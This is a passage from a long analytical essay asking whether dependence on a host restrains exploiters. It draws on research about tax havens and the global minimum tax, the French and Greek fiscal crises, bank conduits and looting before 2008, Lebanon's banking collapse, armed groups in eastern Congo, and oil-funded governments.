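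Corporate tax brings in very roughly an eighth of all tax revenue in rich countries, so losing 8% of it reduces the total by about 1%. Some countries lose a larger share of their corporate tax revenue, such as Britain, which lost 23% in 2023, but even that is far from enough to bring down a state.

### The case for havens

Some economists think that tax havens do other countries some good. Hines found that when firms were 1% more likely to set up a haven subsidiary, their investment and sales in nearby high-tax countries were about two thirds of a percent higher. He later suggested that havens let a government keep taxes high on firms that can't easily leave, while more mobile firms use havens to pay less. In Hong and Smart's 2010 formal model of this, havens may even lead a government to raise its corporate tax rate. World Commerce Review's *Europe's corporate tax trilemma* argues that profit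 shifting lets firms invest where it makes economic sense rather than where taxes are low.

If this is right, part of what looks like exploitation is a discount that the host is content to give. But Slemrod and Wilson reply that governments spend a lot of money fighting havens, which would be odd if they welcomed the discount. Discounts for mobile firms can also lead governments to undercut each other's taxes. Wilson describes a model he built with Mongrain in which two countries that each want as much revenue as possible raise only five ninths as much if they may tax foreign firms more lightly than domestic ones. The result can reverse, though, when many firms can move cheaply. Hines himself says that the extra investment near havens may cost governments a lot of revenue.

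The dependence argument gains little support whether or not tax havens do much harm. If havens are mostly harmless, avoiders' restraint doesn't explain why states survived, because avoidance would have done them little damage anyway.

### What stops avoidance from going further

The drug company's scheme costs the rich country €150 million a year. If that country collects €500 billion in taxes, the loss is 0.03% of its revenue. Like Hardin's herdsman, the company has almost no reason to stop, however badly it needs the state.

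Multinationals needed courts and customers at least as much in 2015 as in 1975, yet the share of foreign profits that they shifted rose ninefold. Gidron and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the growth of a tax-avoidance industry in the 1980s and to American rules from the 1990s that made shifting easier.

American firms also shifted a smaller share of their foreign profits after 2018. The share fell from more than half to 41% by 2023, while among firms from other countries it rose from 27% to 31%. American firms were probably responding to changes in tax law rather than to a new awareness that they needed foreign treasuries. The United States had just cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and introduced measures against profit shifting. Gidron and colleagues call this analysis provisional, and some of the profits may have moved elsewhere. Tax Justice Network, a campaign group,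 claims in *EU losing 5 times Greenland's GDP to Trump's tax conquest* that American multinationals moved twice as much profit into the United States in 2021 as in 2016.

Several other things could explain why avoidance stops where it does, and they don't all have equally good evidence behind them.

*Rising costs* surely matter. A company can move a patent by signing a contract, but it can't move a hospital or a supermarket that way. Once it has moved the profits that are easy to move, moving the rest costs more in fees and restructuring.

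Enforcement has a mixed record. In several studies, stricter checks by tax offices on the prices of transactions within companies seem mainly to have created more work for tax advisers. Rules that reduce the gain from shifting profits look more promising than rules that try to determine the right price.

*Legal risk* can be large. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld an order for Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. (Ireland had spent years in court trying not to receive the money.)

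*Reputation* seems to restrain tax avoiders less than one might hope. Starbucks promised the British government £20 million after a public outcry in 2012, but a 2014 study by Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock found little sign of lasting damage to American companies that had faced accusations over tax shelters, or to their managers.

States probably survive mainly because some taxes are hard to escape. Employers withhold income tax from wages and send it to the state. Under a value-added tax, a business can reclaim the tax on its purchases only if it has invoices from the sellers, so buyers create evidence against sellers who hide their sales. A 2011 study by Kleven and colleagues, based on audits of tens of thousands of Danish taxpayers, found hardly any evasion on income that employers or banks reported to the tax office, but a great deal on income that people reported themselves. The drug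 company therefore pays little tax on its own profit but reliably collects its employees' income tax.

None of this requires avoiders to care whether the state survives. Depending on the state may still affect how they avoid tax, since a company that wants to use the courts has a reason to stay within the law. But fear of prosecution would have the same effect.

### The global minimum tax

States can also reduce the gain from avoiding tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they book them. Many countries began to apply this minimum in 2024.

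If a group pays less than 15% tax in a haven, the haven can collect the difference itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. A haven that refuses to take part therefore loses the revenue without keeping the group's tax bill down.

For the drug company, ignoring an allowance for real activity in the haven, the rule works out as follows (in millions of euros):

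| | Tax in the rich country | Tax on the haven's profits | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No royalty | 175 | 0 | 175 | 0 |
| Royalty, no minimum tax | 25 | 30 | 55 | 120 |
| Royalty, 15% minimum tax | 25 | 90 | 115 | 60 |

The minimum tax halves the saving but doesn't remove it, because 15% is still less than 25%. If the company keeps shifting its profits and the haven collects the new tax, the rich country gets none of the new revenue. Ireland, which received more shifted profit than any other country in 2023, expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer run, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

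The agreement has already lost some of its force. The American government objected to other countries taxing American profits, and in 2025 Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries that did so. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* describes a compromise, reached in January 2026, that lets groups with an American parent escape the top-up taxes other countries would charge on profits booked elsewhere. They must still pay any domestic top-up tax in the country where they book the profit. An American drug company therefore still pays 15% in a haven that has such a tax, but is subject only to America's own rules on foreign income in a haven that doesn't.

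The tax is still spreading. More than 60 countries had implemented it by August 2026, according to *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), from the adviser network GGI. Saudi Arabia will introduce a domestic top-up tax in January 2027, according to Ata's *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027* (2026). OECD Pillars' *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) reports that Sweden's parliament wrote the exemption for American groups into law in November.

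States can defend themselves against tax avoidance, but slowly. A committee advising the European Commission proposed a minimum corporate tax rate of 30% in 1992, and a 15% minimum took effect only in 2024. States could tolerate the delay because they were losing only about 1% of their revenue.

### France before 1789 and Greece before 2010

When a state can't make its better-off citizens pay taxes, only their dependence on it can restrain them from avoiding tax. The cases of France and Greece, whose finances both broke down, suggest that this dependence restrains them little. French nobles and Greek tax evaders both lived off a state they needed while keeping back money it was short of. Neither group was gaming the system in the narrow sense, since the nobles mostly relied on legal exemptions and the Greek evaders broke the law.

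French nobles did not pay the *taille*, the main direct tax, on most of their land, and the clergy paid a "free gift" whose size they negotiated. Nobles owed some newer taxes, but officials often assessed them leniently. Many nobles depended on the crown for offices and pensions, or had lent it money. France spent more than a billion livres on the American War of Independence, nearly all of it borrowed, and by 1788 debt service took about half of the crown's spending.

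In 1787 the French finance minister, Calonne, asked an Assembly of Notables to support a land tax without exemptions. They refused, partly out of self-interest and partly because they didn't trust his accounts or want to give the king a permanent tax that nobody could control. Presumably few of them knew that refusing could lead to a revolution. The high court in Paris also resisted, saying that only the Estates-General, which hadn't met since 1614, could approve new taxes. In August 1788 the treasury suspended part of its payments, and the Estates-General met the following May. Within a few years the nobles had lost their exemptions and titles, and many had lost their land.

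Historians disagree about how much of the collapse to blame on the exemptions. Betty Behrens argued in 1963 that nobles paid considerably more than people had assumed. Peter Mathias and Patrick O'Brien showed in 1976 that the British paid a larger share of their income in tax than the French did, which suggests that France could have carried its debts if it had been able to raise taxes as Britain did. Their finding also fits badly with Olson's view that the Bourbons took about as much as they could. Eugene White put more of the blame, in 1989, on ministers who gave up earlier spending controls. The exemptions probably did more damage by blocking reform than by reducing revenue in any one year.

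Greek banks lent to self-employed people based on what the banks thought they really earned, since everyone knew that their tax returns were too low. Artavanis, Morse and Tsoutsoura used data from a large bank to work out how it judged income, then compared the result with what the borrowers had reported. They concluded that 43 to 45% of self-employed income went unreported. In 2009 that came to €28.2 billion, and the tax on it would have been over €11 billion, or about 30% of that year's deficit. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and private tutors were among the worst offenders.

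Without this evasion, Greece would still have had a deficit of around 10% of its national income, more than three times the EU's limit. If evasion had cost €11 billion a year for the ten years before the crisis, which is probably too high, the total would be a little over a third of Greece's 2009 debt. Nobody knows whether governments would have saved the extra money. Greek governments had also let spending rise quickly and published deficit figures that were far too low. Gourinchas, Philippon and Vayanos concluded in 2017 that Greece's public finances made a severe adjustment inevitable, but that a sizable share of the crisis came from foreign lenders suddenly pulling back.

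The Greek economy then shrank by about a quarter, and the lawyers and doctors lost business along with everyone else. Even when the danger was obvious, their dependence on the state did little to restrain them. In 2010 a bill to audit people in eleven professions where tax evasion was common failed in parliament. Artavanis, Morse and Tsoutsoura point out that many members of parliament came from those professions.

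## Banks and the financial system they need

Banks depend on the financial system even more than tax avoiders depend on the state. A bank borrows for days or weeks and lends for years, so it can fail within a week if its lenders lose confidence. If dependence restrains any exploiter, it should have restrained banks before 2008.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders. He had presumed that banks could protect themselves better than anyone else could, because in his experience loan officers knew far more about the risks than even the Fed's best regulators. In October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, he told a committee of the US Congress that those who had relied on lenders' self-interest, "myself especially, are in a state of shocked disbelief". He said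 he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works and still didn't fully understand what had gone wrong.

Greenspan had trusted banks to protect their own firms, whose owners take the first losses. The dependence argument rests on a stronger assumption, that banks will protect the whole financial system, even though most of the loss from its failure falls on other people.

He did offer two partial explanations. Firms that packaged mortgages into securities believed they could sell them so quickly that their own capital was never at risk. And the models that banks used to measure risk relied on data from the previous two decades, which he called a period of euphoria. The first explanation is incomplete, because banks had kept a lot of the risk themselves.

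### How banks kept the risk and shed the capital

Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with their owners' money, or *capital*, so that owners lose money before depositors do. At the usual rate of 8%, $1 billion of ordinary loans required $80 million of capital. Many banks got round this requirement with *asset-backed commercial paper conduits*. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes in detail how these conduits worked.

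A conduit is a separate company that a bank sets up to hold loans and securities. Suppose it buys $1 billion of mortgages that will run for several years. It pays for them by selling commercial paper, mostly to money market funds. Commercial paper is debt that typically falls due within 30 days, so the conduit has to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The funds want a safe investment and may know little about the mortgages, but the bank has promised to repay them if the conduit can't.

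The wording of this promise determined how much capital the bank needed. A *credit guarantee*, under which the bank pays regardless of what happens to the mortgages, required the full $80 million. A *liquidity guarantee*, under which it pays only if the mortgages are not in default, required nothing in the United States until 2004 and $8 million after that. Regulators assumed that a liquidity guarantee covered only a temporary shortage of buyers for the paper. But banks defined default by slow-moving measures, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, so the paper would almost always fall due before the mortgages counted as in default. A nervous investor could wait a few weeks and collect from the bank. The bank therefore carried nearly the same risk as under a credit guarantee, with at most a tenth of the capital.

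American banks also had to get around a simpler limit on their total assets. After the energy company Enron used similar companies to hide its debts, the board that sets American accounting standards told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets, but exempted any bank that sold the conduit's *expected loss*. Defaults had been rare, so the expected loss was roughly 0.1% of the assets. A bank with a $1 billion conduit could sell a note for about $1 million and keep the risk of any larger losses. Citibank restructured two conduits with about $93 billion of paper in this way, leaving less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

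Acharya and colleagues have good evidence that capital rules were the reason banks used conduits this way. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduits, and their banks set up none. Elsewhere, banks with less equity relative to their assets used more liquidity guarantees, but not more credit guarantees, which saved no capital. The conduits' outstanding commercial paper barely grew while American rules were in doubt, then doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

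The business earned surprisingly little. The few banks that published figures made about 0.1% a year, or $1 million on our $1 billion conduit. Acharya and colleagues estimate that holding full capital would have cost an extra $4 million a year, so the conduit would have lost money. If the mortgages lost 5% of their value, that would wipe out fifty years of income. Yet some banks put more into conduits than they had in regulatory capital:

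| Bank, January 2007 | Conduit paper ($ billion) | Regulatory capital ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 92.7 | 90.9 |
| ABN Amro | 68.6 | 31.2 |
| Bank of America | 45.7 | 91.1 |
| Deutsche Bank | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| Sachsen Landesbank | 12.5 | 1.3 |

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them. This alarmed buyers of conduit paper. Within a day, the premium that conduits paid on overnight loans rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and by December the market for conduit paper had shrunk to $833 billion. Sachsen Landesbank couldn't honour its guarantees and needed a bailout eight days after the run began.

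Nearly all the investors got their money back, including everyone covered by a liquidity guarantee. The banks and other firms that had set up the conduits bore the losses. Nobody has published the amounts, but if the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, these firms lost $68 billion to $204 billion, including $51 billion to $154 billion for commercial banks. Outside investors lost at most about $5 billion.

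This is awkward for the remedy that Greenspan proposed to Congress, which was to make firms keep a meaningful part of the securities they create. Banks with conduits already bore almost all of the direct losses, and it didn't make them careful enough. (They bore much less of the damage to everyone else.)

### Owners who bankrupt their own firm

*Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) works out when owners gain by destroying their own firm. It compares *V*, what the firm is worth if its owners run it honestly, with *M*, the most they can take out of it before it fails. The owners do best by running the firm well if *M* is less than *V*, and by taking *M* and leaving the firm's lenders with the loss if *M* is greater. This resembles the earlier choice between sparing a host and seizing it, except that the owners can also seize money the firm has borrowed.

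Private lenders would soon stop lending to such a firm. Large-scale looting therefore usually needs a government guarantee, such as deposit insurance, which lets the firm keep borrowing from people who have no reason to worry about whether the firm can repay them.

The main example is the American savings and loans, or thrifts, which took deposits and made mortgage loans. Interest rates rose so far around 1980 that the industry owed more than $100 billion beyond what its assets were worth. The government didn't want to cover the shortfall, so it loosened the rules in the hope that the thrifts would recover. It lowered the capital requirement from 5% of assets to 3%, let thrifts lend far more freely to property developers, and allowed a single person to own a thrift, which had previously needed at least 400 shareholders.

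Suppose that an owner puts $3 million into a thrift and takes in $97 million of insured deposits at 10% interest. The thrift lends all $100 million to a developer at 20%, for an office block that nobody needs. The loan includes $20 million to cover its own first year of interest, and the remaining $80 million pays for land, building work and the developer's fees. The thrift's first year then looks excellent:

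| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Interest from the developer, paid out of the loan | 20.0 |
| Interest paid to depositors | 9.7 |
| Reported profit, paid out to the owner | 10.3 |
| Capital still on the books | 3.0 |

When the interest money runs out, the developer defaults and the office block sells for $40 million. The government has to pay depositors the other $57 million. The owner has taken out $10.3 million, whereas an honest investment at 10% would have turned the original $3 million into $3.3 million. So *M* is about three times *V*. The owner's gain of about $7 million costs the government $57 million, largely because $80 million went into a building worth half as much.

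As a rule of thumb, looting pays when a firm can report a return that exceeds its true return by more than its capital requirement. In the example, the gap is 10 percentage points and the requirement is 3%. New thrifts could start with only 0.15% capital, so the owner could have done nearly the same thing with $150,000.

Economists had mostly explained the thrifts' losses as gambling by owners with little left to lose. Akerlof and Romer reply that a gambler wants the gamble to succeed, so he has reason to check borrowers and keep costs down. But many thrifts kept no proper loan records, and some didn't even make borrowers fill out an application. In Texas, some of the finished buildings were so badly built that their new owners bulldozed them.

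Most of the looting in these accounts was illegal, so it goes beyond gaming in the narrow sense. That is partly because the evidence comes from court cases, but Akerlof and Romer also think the legal opportunities were smaller. They don't claim that every thrift was looted. At some thrifts with many small shareholders, the managers wanted to keep their jobs and reputations, and they did not loot even though looting would have made the shareholders more money. This supports the dependence argument, since the people who needed the firm to survive held back. The cleanup cost about $150 billion, most of it public money, and nobody knows exactly how much of that was due to looting.

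*The Looting of America's Coffers* (Leonhardt 2009) revived the idea during the next crisis. The idea doesn't fit conduits very well. An owner who wanted to drain a bank would look for assets with a very high reported return, and conduits earned 0.1% a year. Banks that took so much risk for so little income more likely thought there was hardly any risk.

### Did the bankers see it coming?

After Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns collapsed in 2008, press reports largely assumed that their executives had lost their fortunes along with their firms. James Cayne, who had run Bear Stearns until that January, sold shares once worth about $1 billion for $61 million. If the executives had so much to lose, it seems they can't have known what they were doing.

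*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) calculates that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives collected about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman from cash bonuses and share sales. That was considerably more than their shares had been worth in 2000, so they came out ahead over the period even though the shares they still held lost nearly all their value. *Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped*, a newspaper article by the same three researchers, says the executives were "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by" their leadership.

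Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied almost a hundred large American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) and found no sign that chief executives had sold shares ahead of the crisis. The average chief executive lost about $30 million on shares, and the median about $5 million. Banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and may have done worse.

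The two studies disagree less about the facts than it seems, because their calculations start at different dates. An executive with $50 million of shares in 2000 might take out $80 million over the next seven years and still hold $100 million at the peak. If the firm then fails, the executive has lost $100 million since the peak but is $30 million better off than if they had sold all their shares in 2000.

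Dependence may have failed to restrain the banks for different reasons. If executives could get rich before the firm failed, their horizons were too short, since a bonus paid in 2005 was safe whatever happened in 2008. If they kept their shares because they expected the price to rise, they didn't know about the danger, and longer horizons would not have helped much. Bebchuk and colleagues show that the executives had a motive to take too much risk, but not that they acted on it.

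*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) provides further evidence that bankers did not foresee the crash. Cheng, Raina and Xiong traced the personal home purchases of about 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities. People who expected a crash would presumably have sold their houses or put off buying. These managers did no better with their own homes than lawyers or stock analysts, and many bought bigger or second homes during the boom.

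But even bankers who knew roughly what was coming could see no point in stopping alone. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, not conduits. A bank that stopped early would have lost profits to competitors and still suffered in the crash, like a herdsman who alone limits his herd on Hardin's pasture.

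Ignorance seems to me the best-supported explanation for most of the bankers' behavior. It was probably not accidental, since someone who earns a large bonus from a product that looks safe has little reason to examine it more closely.

### Rescue as a substitute for restraint

A bank's lenders can restrain it even if its managers don't, by charging higher interest when it takes more risk. They stop doing this when they expect the state to repay them.

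Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $5 million of capital. It can switch to riskier loans that bring in an extra $1 million in a good year but have a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million. On average, the switch loses $1.1 million a year. But the owners can lose only their $5 million, so they gain an average of $0.4 million a year. The bank's lenders bear the other $15 million of a bad year's loss unless the bank is rescued. Lenders who expect no rescue will demand about $1.5 million a year in extra interest, so the owners will stay with the safer loans. If the lenders expect a rescue, they will demand nothing extra, and the owners will switch.

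A bank's owners may still lose everything in a bad year. Bear Stearns's shareholders got $10 a share in its rescue, less than a tenth of the price a year earlier. A rescue therefore works as a substitute mainly because it protects the lenders, who then have no reason to restrain the bank.

Chile had gone through this a generation earlier. In 1979 its government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar, a rate that soon became unrealistic. According to Akerlof and Romer, banks could borrow dollars abroad at about 15%, while peso loans earned about 50%. A bank could lend its dollars to a company in the same business group, the company could lend the money out in pesos, and the group's owners could pocket the difference until the peso fell. Foreign banks charged little for the risk because they expected the Chilean government to take over the debts. The peso and the banks collapsed in 1982, and the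 government took over much of the debt. Chile's state-owned Banco del Estado and the local branches of foreign banks had stayed out of this business and remained solvent.

Piergiorgio Alessandri and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England describe the wider pattern in *Banking on the State* (2009). For centuries, rulers ruined banks by failing to repay them, but more recently states have had to save banks. Each rescue leads banks and their lenders to expect another, so banks take more risk and the next rescue has to be larger. Alessandri and Haldane estimate that Britain, the United States and the euro area offered over $14 trillion of support in the crisis, almost a quarter of the world's yearly output. Much of this consisted of guarantees that nobody had to use. A state's promise never to rescue banks again isn't believable, because in the next crisis a rescue will again look better than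 a collapse.

Haldane estimated in *The $100 Billion Question* (2010) that expected government support saved Britain's five largest banks over £50 billion a year in borrowing costs between 2007 and 2009. That period includes the worst of the crisis, so the figure for a normal year would be lower.

Expected rescue also gives banks a reason to take the same risks. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole show that a central bank will find it hard not to help when many banks are in trouble at once. A bank that fails alone may get nothing, so failing alongside others is safer. This reverses the dependence argument, because the more a bank's failure would endanger the financial system, the more confidently its lenders can expect a rescue.

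### Lebanon after 2019

Nobody was left to pay for a rescue of Lebanon's banks. From 1997 the country's central bank held the pound at about 1,500 to the dollar. Lebanon imported far more than it exported, and its government ran large deficits, so the country needed a constant supply of dollars. Its banks attracted them by paying high interest on deposits, many of them from Lebanese living abroad, and lent much of the money to the central bank and the government at still higher rates. Neither could earn enough dollars to repay it, so the banks had to pay interest on old deposits out of new ones. The World Bank's review of Lebanon's public finances, *Ponzi Finance?* (2022), compares this to a Ponzi scheme.

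When new deposits slowed, the central bank offered the banks better terms for bringing in dollars. By some estimates, one set of deals in 2016 earned them about $5 billion. By 2019, claims on the central bank and the state made up roughly 70% of the banks' assets. That October the banks closed for two weeks, then let most customers withdraw only small amounts. The government defaulted on its foreign debt in March 2020.

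The Lebanese pound has since lost more than 98% of its value, and trades at around 89,500 to the dollar. The World Bank estimates that the economy shrank by almost 40% between 2019 and 2024, before growing modestly in 2025. The banks and the central bank have a combined shortfall of more than $70 billion, about three times the country's annual output after the collapse. In December 2025 the cabinet approved a draft law that would repay deposits of up to $100,000 over four years and give larger depositors long-term securities for the rest.

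The banks needed the pound and their depositors' trust, but a bank that turned down the central bank's terms would have lost the profits without saving the currency. The people who ran the banks could also move their money abroad. Alain Bifani, a senior finance official who resigned in 2020, said bankers had moved up to $6 billion out of the country while ordinary customers couldn't get at their savings. Those who might have stopped the scheme often benefited from it. In 2016 the economist Jad Chaaban found that 18 of the 20 largest banks had major shareholders with links to the political elite.

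The World Bank puts most of the blame on Lebanon's political elite, not the banks, and the central bank invited the banks to do what they did. Lebanon is therefore an imperfect example of private firms exploiting a state, but it does show that a currency and a banking system can fail even when almost everyone who profits from them also depends on them.

### Who saved the system in 2008?

A defender of the dependence argument can point out that Lebanon is unusual. In 2008 banks in much richer countries came close to disaster, but people could still withdraw cash and the dollar kept its value. Some banks had also been careful. Wells Fargo, for example, had no conduits.

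The financial system needed a lot of help to get through the crisis, which suggests that the banks' own restraint had not kept it going. Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor at the Fed, told the official inquiry that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two. Greenspan told the U.S. Congress that banks would need support that only the state's credit could provide. Henry Waxman, who chaired the committee that heard Greenspan, said in a statement published by the Office of Speaker Emerita Pelosi that no member had wanted to vote for the $700 billion rescue, but that doing nothing would have been even worse.

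The American government got back more than it had put into the banks, but they recovered in markets that the government and the Fed were supporting. Lenders who might otherwise have pulled out knew that the state was backing the banks. The repayment therefore doesn't show, as the defender might argue, that the banks were in less trouble than they seemed.

Iceland's experience is hard to reconcile with the argument that banks spared the system they depended on by taking only as much risk as they thought the state could cover. Its three main banks had grown to about ten times the size of the country's economy, far more than the state could rescue, and all three failed within about a week in October 2008. A parliamentary commission later found that the banks' largest owners had also been among their largest borrowers. Ireland did rescue its banks, at a cost of about €64 billion, and by 2010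 the state itself needed a rescue from the EU and the International Monetary Fund.

The financial system survived in most countries because states and central banks were strong enough to save it, and even there the damage was enormous. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009. American regulators did not abolish the special treatment of conduits until January 2010, more than two years after the run and more than five years after they had made that treatment permanent.

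## What exploiters do when they need their hosts less

If need restrains exploiters, they should take more once they need their hosts less. Armed groups and governments that live off a population are a better test of this than tax avoiders and banks, which still needed courts, customers and lenders while they took more. These rulers' hosts are the people who pay them, and their need for those people can change quickly, for example when the price of a mineral jumps or an oil field starts producing.

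### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

The Congolese government has had little control over much of the country's east since the 1990s. Militias, foreign rebels and army officers working for themselves tax mines and villages there, and some of them run courts. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, used two jumps in mineral prices to find out when such groups settle down as stationary bandits. (The study appeared in a journal in 2020.)

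The first price jump came in 2000, when Sony announced the PlayStation 2. The console needed coltan, an ore that eastern Congo produces, and buyers bid the price up from $90 a kilogram to $590, though it had collapsed by the end of the year. The second jump, in gold, was slower. Investors looking for a safe place for their money drove up the price, especially after 2006, and by 2012 it had reached up to six times its earlier level.

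Coltan is hard to hide. Porters carry it away from the mine on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group only has to block the path and take its share. A gold miner typically finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams a day, and can hide it by swallowing it. An armed group can charge miners for permission to work, but it can collect much of the gold money more easily in the villages where the miners' families spend it, on average ten hours' walk from the mine.

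Ten surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages and reconstructed what armed groups had done there, and at 411 nearby mines, in every year from 1995 to 2013. Sánchez de la Sierra then compared places with coltan to places without it as the coltan price changed, and did the same for gold. He used American prices, because an armed group might influence the local price but could hardly move the world market. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance of each outcome when the price is about 2.7 times as high. (The odd factor comes from working with logarithms. Doubling the price would have about 70% of the effect.)

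| | Coltan price | Gold price |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks the mine or village | +20 | no clear effect |
| An armed group taxes output leaving the mine | +6 | no clear effect |
| An armed group controls the mine | +7 | no clear effect |
| An armed group controls the village | no clear effect | +12 |
| An armed group protects the village | no clear effect | +15 |
| An armed group runs a tax office in the village | −5 | +7 |

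The armed groups went where they could collect taxes and protected what they taxed, as Olson would have predicted. But the coltan boom also brought a wave of attacks as groups fought over the mines.

The last row is the most relevant to need. To get money from gold, armed groups had to tax the village economy, so they built up tax offices. When coltan became valuable, groups could collect enough at the mine, and they dismantled tax offices and courts in the villages nearby. Part of this drop could reflect different groups moving in, but it is larger, about 8 points for both tax offices and courts, when Sánchez de la Sierra compares each group only with itself. He calls this an administrative version of the "resource curse", the idea that mineral wealth makes governments worse.

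Villagers didn't necessarily become poorer as a result. He measured their welfare by how many cattle they acquired, how many weddings they held (which are expensive there) and how many people moved in, and the coltan boom raised this measure even where there was no armed group. The sixfold rise in the price of coltan may have mattered more to villagers than losing a court run by a militia.

Whether villagers gained from being taxed depended on who taxed them. Compared with having no armed group in control, a militia raised the welfare index by about a quarter of a standard deviation and the Congolese army by about a third, while groups with foreign ties had no clear effect. All three taxed mines, and each provided security at mines in more than 60% of the years it controlled them. Needing the mines' output was therefore enough to make foreign groups protect them, but not enough to make villagers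 clearly better off.

Sánchez de la Sierra attributes this to militias and the army caring more about the population. That is plausible, but the militia result comes mainly from regional militias, which only 20% of households regarded as legitimate, hardly more than the 17% for foreign groups. The figures also rest on people's memories of events up to two decades earlier, and armed groups may have chosen villages that were about to do well anyway. He tried to address the second problem by looking at villages that armed groups left after a 2003 peace agreement, and again found a benefit from militias and no reliable one from foreign groups.

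### From taxing villages to pillaging them

One of these foreign groups, the FDLR, descended from the Rwandan soldiers and militias that carried out the 1994 genocide. It was among the most brutal groups in the region, but by 2009 it rarely attacked villages in one area of South Kivu about the size of Rhode Island. It taxed nearly all the villages there and ran courts in most of them. In an average village it collected about $500 a year in poll tax and stole goods worth about $80.

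From March 2009, some 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers pushed the FDLR, an armed group, out of villages it had been taxing. The group retreated to a nearby forest, from which it could no longer tax the villages but could still raid them at night. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) compares these villages with others before and after the operation, and quotes a former fighter who said that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". The chance that the FDLR would pillage a village in a given year rose by 23 percentage points, from 9%. It did not rise in villages the group had held elsewhere, and attacks to punish villagers or retake territory did not clearly increase.

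This is unusually direct evidence for the dependence argument, since the same armed group went from protecting to robbing the same people. Benevolence is an unlikely explanation for its earlier restraint. The survey included only 18 such villages, though. Also, the FDLR's need for their food and cattle surely didn't fall when it had to live in a forest, but it could no longer expect to come back every month to collect. In terms of the five conditions, its horizon shortened while its need stayed the same or grew, and the need then made it more dangerous.

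The army had weakened the exploiter but could not protect the host. The published version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025), also reports that pillaging did not increase where the government negotiated with rebels instead. But negotiating damaged the government's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

### Rulers who live on oil

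Oil revenue can make a government less dependent on its taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and several other differences. He suggested three reasons. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. Finally, a country can get rich from oil without developing the schooling and the varied, skilled jobs that might make its people harder to rule.

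Ross's later review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. Under certain conditions, petroleum also makes civil conflict more likely in poor and middle-income countries.

But comparing countries with each other may be misleading. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might explain both its dependence on oil and its lack of elections. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2009), using data that go back to 1800 in the published version. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise less fully, as it relies more on oil. They found no such pattern.

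Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then gained control of it, often by nationalising the companies. Ross and Andersen also argue that the earlier study wrongly assumed that oil's relationship to democracy had stayed the same for two centuries.

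The reply fits the dependence argument well, because oil in the ground doesn't make a ruler independent of taxpayers if a foreign company keeps the money. But this reading of the data would also appeal to anyone hoping to find a curse, and a few decades of data can't settle the matter when many other things changed over the same period. Oil may help democracy in some places. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that in unequal countries such as Venezuela, oil money made the rich less afraid that voters would tax them, and so less inclined to back a coup.

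Governments with oil can still have reason to provide for their people. Gulf monarchies provide cheap fuel, health care and many public jobs, and when protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi government promised about $130 billion in new spending. Although it didn't need its citizens' taxes, it still needed them not to revolt. That need gives citizens some protection, but a government can also spend its oil money on police to suppress a revolt.

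### Norway's head start

Norway found a large oil field in 1969 and remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. By 1969 its constitution was more than 150 years old, and both men and women had been able to vote for more than 50 years. It also had a competent civil service, and its citizens were used to paying taxes. Since the 1990s it has put its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. A rule from 2001 lets the government spend, on average, only about the fund's expected return, which was originally set at 4% of its value a year and is now 3%.

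So institutions can outlast the need that may have helped to create them. The voters who might have lost their influence already had enough of it to decide what happened to the money. But in a country that finds oil before it has working elections, nobody is in a position to impose such a rule.

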